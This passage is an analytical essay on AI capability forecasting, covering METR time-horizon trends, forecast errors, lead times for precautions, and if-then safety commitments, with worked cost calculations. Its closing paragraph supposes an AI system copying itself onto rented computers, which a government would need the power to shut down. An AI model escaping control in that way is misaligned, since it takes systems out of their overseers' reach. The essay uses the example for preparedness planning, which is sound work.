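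METR's May estimate for an early Claude Mythos Preview exceeded Cotra's 20th percentile with seven months of the year left. The estimate was at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, so it can't show whether her upper percentiles were too low.

The 80% interval in METR's original study, which put the one-month horizon no earlier than mid-2028, now also looks too late. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, even the slow doubling time of 196 days would reach one month a little before then. The interval could still be right. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest of METR's alternative estimates, the slow rate would reach one month in autumn 2028.

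### Too little weight on fast progress

The forecasts of near-term progress were too narrow, and progress was mostly faster than they predicted. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from a wider group with 18 months of progress and also found that most were too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's own March 2025 estimates of what a continued trend would bring by the end of 2026 were also too low.

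The longer-range forecasts had a different problem. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th percentile of 2085 for the Automated Coder. By the following November, his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, was also in 2027. If the new forecast is right, the old one was very wide but put most of its probability on dates that were too late.

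Most of these errors come from one unexpectedly fast year, so they are weaker evidence that forecasts predict dates that are too late than the same number of independent errors would be. The evidence for the long-range forecasts is weaker still. Neither milestone has been reached, so the old forecasts can only be compared with newer ones by the same people, not with what happened.

Some forecasts were also too fast, including AI 2027 on most of its measures. Naam argues that both that scenario and extrapolations of METR's curve greatly overestimate the length of the research tasks that AI can do inside OpenAI and Google. If he is right, forecasters have underestimated AI's test results but overestimated what those results would mean for real work. Moving every date earlier in response to last year's surprises would correct the first error and make the second worse.

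The AI Futures Project's adjustments for unknown mistakes show how hard it is to guess in advance which way a model is wrong. Lifland set his forecasts later than the model's in April and December 2025, and Halstead thought in August 2026 that unknown problems should shift the median later. The adjustment helped in 2025, when the model's mistakes had made it too fast. In November 2026 the model turned out to have been too slow, so the same adjustment had made the forecasts worse. Kokotajlo widened his distribution on both sides in December and left the median alone, which was the safer way to allow for a mistake he couldn't identify.

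## What a better forecast is worth when less time is left

A forecast of when AI will cross a threshold is useful only while there is still time to act on it. Precautions such as training inspectors, passing a law or securing a data centre against theft can take months or years, and this time is called their *lead time*. A precaution with a two-year lead time helps only if work on it starts at least two years before the crossing. A forecast made six months before the crossing is too late for that precaution, however accurate it is, so planning it depends on how accurate forecasts are two years ahead.

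### When to start

Suppose forecasts made two years ahead are typically wrong by a year in either direction. That error is about the middle of the range that Farmer and Lafond's formula gives for a seven-year record and a seven-month doubling time. A government that starts a precaution that takes two years to complete when the central forecast puts the threshold two years away has a 50% chance of finishing in time.

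To be 90% sure, the government needs a margin of about 1.3 times the typical error. But starting earlier means relying on a longer-range forecast, which has a larger error and so needs a larger margin. Under the same formula, the government has to start when the threshold is still about 48 months away in the central forecast, twice the lead time.

If forecasters could halve their error, the government could wait until the central forecast was 33 months away and be just as safe. That would give it about 15 extra months to keep its money and learn more. Halving the lead time would give it slightly longer, because it could then wait until the central forecast was 29 months away.

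### Acting now or waiting a year

Whether to act on today's forecast or wait for a better one also depends on costs. Suppose a government could set up, in two years and for $1 billion, a unit with the staff and legal powers to shut down a dangerous AI system. If AI crosses the threshold before the unit is ready, it causes $10 billion in damage, all of which the unit would have prevented. The government can start now or wait for another year of data.

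If the crossing comes within two years, the unit will be too late whether setup starts now or after another year of data. If it comes in the third year, the unit will be ready in time only if setup starts now. After that, either choice works. But the threshold may be so distant that setting up the unit now would waste money, and another year of data might show this.

Leave aside the first two years, and suppose there is a 10% chance of a crossing in the third year, a 40% chance of one later on, and a 50% chance that the threshold is too distant to matter. Starting now costs $1 billion. If the new data would always reveal a distant threshold, waiting costs on average, in billions,

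0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.4

So the government should start now, despite a 50% chance of a false alarm. A year of data is rarely that conclusive. If it reveals a distant threshold only a quarter of the time, the average cost of waiting rises to about $1.8 billion.

More generally, let p be the chance of a crossing in the third year, q the chance of a distant threshold, r the chance that the data would reveal it, C the cost of the precaution and D the damage. Waiting pays only if

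p × (D − C) < r × q × C

The left side is the expected loss from starting too late, and the right side is the expected saving from avoiding a false alarm. The table shows the value of p at which waiting is no longer worthwhile, assuming q is 50% and D is $10 billion.

| Cost of a false alarm | Data always reveal a distant threshold | Data reveal it a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.5% | 0.1% |
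| $1 billion | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| $2 billion | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| $4 billion | 33% | 8.3% |

Real AI forecasts can be wide and still give probabilities above these values. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder had a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a median of early 2032, which implies an average probability of about 9% a year between those dates. A two-year precaution started that month would have been ready in December 2027, and waiting a year would have left 2028 uncovered. At a cost of $1 billion, a 9% chance of the Automated Coder arriving in 2028 is enough to justify starting at once, even for someone whose median was six years away.

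A forecast of an earlier date can weaken the case for a slow precaution. By November 2026, Lifland's median for a more demanding milestone was 2027. On that forecast, a two-year precaution would probably be late even if it started immediately, so the money might do more good spent on something faster. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend beginning preparations immediately and giving priority to actions that governments can carry out quickly, because many of the preparations they describe would not be finished in time on the shortest credible timelines.

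### How engineers score a forecast

Engineers who predict when equipment will fail measure this with the *prognostic horizon*. *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance*, by Saxena, Celaya and colleagues, describes it among metrics that came out of a NASA aviation safety project. It is the time between when a method's predictions first become reliable enough and when the part reaches the end of its life. A prediction is reliable enough if it places at least a minimum probability inside an error band around the true end of life. The engineer chooses both the minimum and the band, basing the band on how long a repair takes.

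Suppose a part fails after 240 hours, the band is 20 hours either way, and the minimum probability is 50%. If hour 150 is when the prediction first puts half its probability between 220 and 260 hours, the prognostic horizon is 90 hours. That is enough time if ordering and fitting a new part takes 60 hours. If that takes 120 hours, the forecast comes too late to be useful, however precise it becomes in the last few hours. Saxena and colleagues also define an "end of useful predictions", after which updating the forecast is pointless because no repair could finish in time.

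The band can be wider on the early side, because engineers often prefer a prediction that is too early to one that is too late. A stricter test requires the error to stay within a fixed percentage of the remaining life, such as 10%. Forecasts from a trend tend to do worse on this test as the threshold approaches. But a precaution with a fixed lead time doesn't need that much precision, so the fixed band is the better test for it.

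Engineers can calculate a prognostic horizon only once they know when the part failed. Nobody can calculate one yet for the Automated Coder, but METR's curve has passed lower thresholds, such as the 12 hours that Claude Opus 4.6 reached in February 2026. The table shows how late a forecaster would have expected a model to reach 12 hours, extrapolating from each of three earlier models with the two doubling times in METR's original study.

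| Starting point | 207-day doubling time | 143-day doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 13 months late | 5 months late |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 10 months late | 5 months late |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 7 months late | 4 months late |

If a forecast can be off by up to six months either way, the long-run trend never became reliable enough before the crossing. The faster trend was reliable enough from the start, so its prognostic horizon was about 11 months. That would have been enough time for a precaution that takes six months but not for one that takes two years, although in early 2025 nobody knew that the faster trend was the one to use.

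This is only one crossing, and both trends look slow because the 
threshold is a level that an unusually strong model reached. METR also revised its tasks in January 2026, which raised the horizons of newer models, so part of the error comes from the change of test. A fairer score would average over many thresholds chosen in advance.

Saxena and colleagues also describe a "paradox of prognostics". When a part is predicted to fail, ignoring the prediction risks the failure, but repairing the part makes the prediction impossible to check. AI forecasts have the same problem. If a government slows AI development because of a forecast, the threshold arrives later and the forecast looks wrong. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts can also bring a threshold closer by attracting money and talent.

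### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an *evidence dilemma* for policymakers, because AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may introduce ineffective or even harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The previous edition, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes, warned that waiting could even "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt suddenly. In the example, this corresponds to capabilities crossing the threshold before the unit is ready.

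Sarma and colleagues present the arguments for and against acting early. Those in favor argue that being unprepared could do severe harm, and that much of the preparation would be useful anyway. If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that started in the 2020s will still have gained technical experts and the ability to test and monitor AI systems. A false alarm would therefore waste only part of the preparation, so a lower probability of early arrival is enough to justify preparing.

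People who favour waiting argue that early measures take resources from present problems. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over startups, hold back open-source developers and discourage research. This harm is easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions researchers never pursued. The argument from catastrophe can also justify almost any amount of spending if taken far enough.

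The case for waiting is strongest when early measures are likely to be the wrong ones. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give the example of the United Kingdom, where pandemic influenza topped the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was COVID-19, and the preparations had not anticipated that people without symptoms could spread it. A misdirected measure wastes resources, as a precaution against a false alarm does, but it also fails to prevent the damage.

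The earlier example can include this risk. Suppose a unit designed now would work only half the time, while one designed after another year of evidence would work 80% of the time. The data still reveal a distant threshold a quarter of the time. In billions, the average costs are

starting now: 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5

waiting: 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × (1 + 0.2 × 10) + 0.5 × 0.75 × 1 ≈ 2.6

Although the chance of an early crossing is still 10%, waiting is now better because the extra year improves the precaution itself. A more accurate date would not improve the precaution, so the argument for waiting depends more on better knowledge of what to do than on better timelines.

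Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, proposes a way to avoid choosing between acting now and waiting. He accepts that rules made too early could be badly designed, but thinks research on AI risk could easily take decades to mature. So he wants companies to adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. In the example, this means starting the unit now and redesigning it after a year, which is better than waiting if the redesign costs less than about $350 million, roughly a third of the original price. Karnofsky's approach therefore suits measures that are easy to change, such as a company's testing procedures, better than laws or institutions that are hard to undo.

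Preparing for many scenarios at once also reduces the risk of misdirected measures. Mengesha and colleagues rated how useful various government capabilities would be in crises ranging from cyberattacks to loss of control over an AI system. The ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. The study was a pilot that covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each.

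They also point out that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. A government that relied on it alone would start too late on any precaution that takes more than two years to put in place.

### Commitments that wait for a measurement

Many AI companies have tried to avoid forecasting by making *if-then commitments*, which are promises to apply certain safeguards if a test shows that a model has a particular dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of which rely on thresholds of this kind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that such commitments are attractive because, apart from the testing itself, they don't have to slow AI development until a model meets the condition. People who disagree about timelines can therefore agree on the same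 commitment.

But the trigger has to come early enough to leave time to put the safeguards in place. Suppose the danger begins at a time horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, and the safeguards take a year. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows about sevenfold in that year, so the trigger has to be set at 24 hours. With a doubling time of 196 days it could be set at 46 hours, and with 89 days it would have to be set at 10. So the company still has to forecast the growth rate, even though it no longer has to forecast the date.

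The company also has to be able to measure when a model reaches the trigger. METR's old tasks could not have reliably shown when a model reached a 24-hour time horizon. To allow for a twofold error, a cautious company would set the trigger at 12 hours instead, which Claude Opus 4.6 has already reached.

Most companies' triggers are much vaguer than this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift" towards biological weapons, which identify the right concern but don't specify how much uplift counts. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned in a request for proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

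Even a trigger with a number can be hard to check. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Estimates of coding uplift in 2026 ranged from 1.04 to 4. By the formula in Kwa's model, these estimates imply that AI was doing between 4% and 75% of the coding, so observers could not agree whether even coding, which is only one part of AI research, had passed 50%.

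Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. After METR's study of the company in November 2026, thezvi quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold. The company had not yet published its own assessment, so outsiders learned of the possible crossing only afterwards, from a study whose key evidence they could not see. Anyone who waited for that news before starting on a safeguard that takes a year to prepare would have started too late.

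In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its next safety level, including the warning signs to test for, before it trained models that needed the current one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having defined those warning signs in detail. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for the next level. The warning signs would have given the company time to prepare before a model reached those thresholds, which mark the point at which it has become dangerous.

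Some designs handle lead time better. Magic, a company that develops AI for coding, uses scores on ordinary benchmarks as an early trigger for tests of dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Magic says it will stop developing a model that passes the trigger scores before those tests are ready, and resume once they are. The early trigger is easy to measure, and a false alarm mostly just leads to some unneeded testing.

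In 2025 several companies applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. This approach leads to more false alarms but fewer late responses.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that any such trigger should set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay hard for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They prefer triggers that make planners reassess the situation. This avoids committing a government to a response that no longer fits, but the reassessment takes time, which planners have to add to the lead time.

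### Accuracy without waiting

In the original example, the unit works and a year of data reveals a distant threshold a quarter of the time. That information would be worth $125 million to the government if it were available today, but waiting a year for it costs about $775 million more than starting now.

Longer test tasks are one way to get information sooner. Fifty skilled people, each doing one month-long task, could show how long the tasks take humans within a month. At $150 an hour, their time would cost about $1.25 million. Writing and checking the tasks would add to the cost and the time, but probably not enough to change the comparison. Sarma and colleagues also recommend tests with new questions every month and secret test sets that companies can't train on. They think annual assessments would be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s.

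Access to unreleased models lets outsiders see the trend earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that METR's researchers had seen benchmark scores for such models and interviewed staff. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Four months is almost a full doubling at the 131-day rate, so anyone who saw only public models was that far behind.

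Slowing AI development would also give forecasters and governments more time. The blog Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, but objects that nobody can confirm the delay because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make every leading AI company wait 60 to 90 days. A single 90-day wait is short compared with a two-year lead time, though repeated waits could add up.

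Governments can shorten the lead time. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that states decide well before a threshold who will act and with what authority and resources. States can make these decisions without a forecast of when the threshold might be reached. For example, a government can settle in advance which agency would be responsible if an AI system copied itself onto rented computers, and what legal power the agency would need to shut those computers down.
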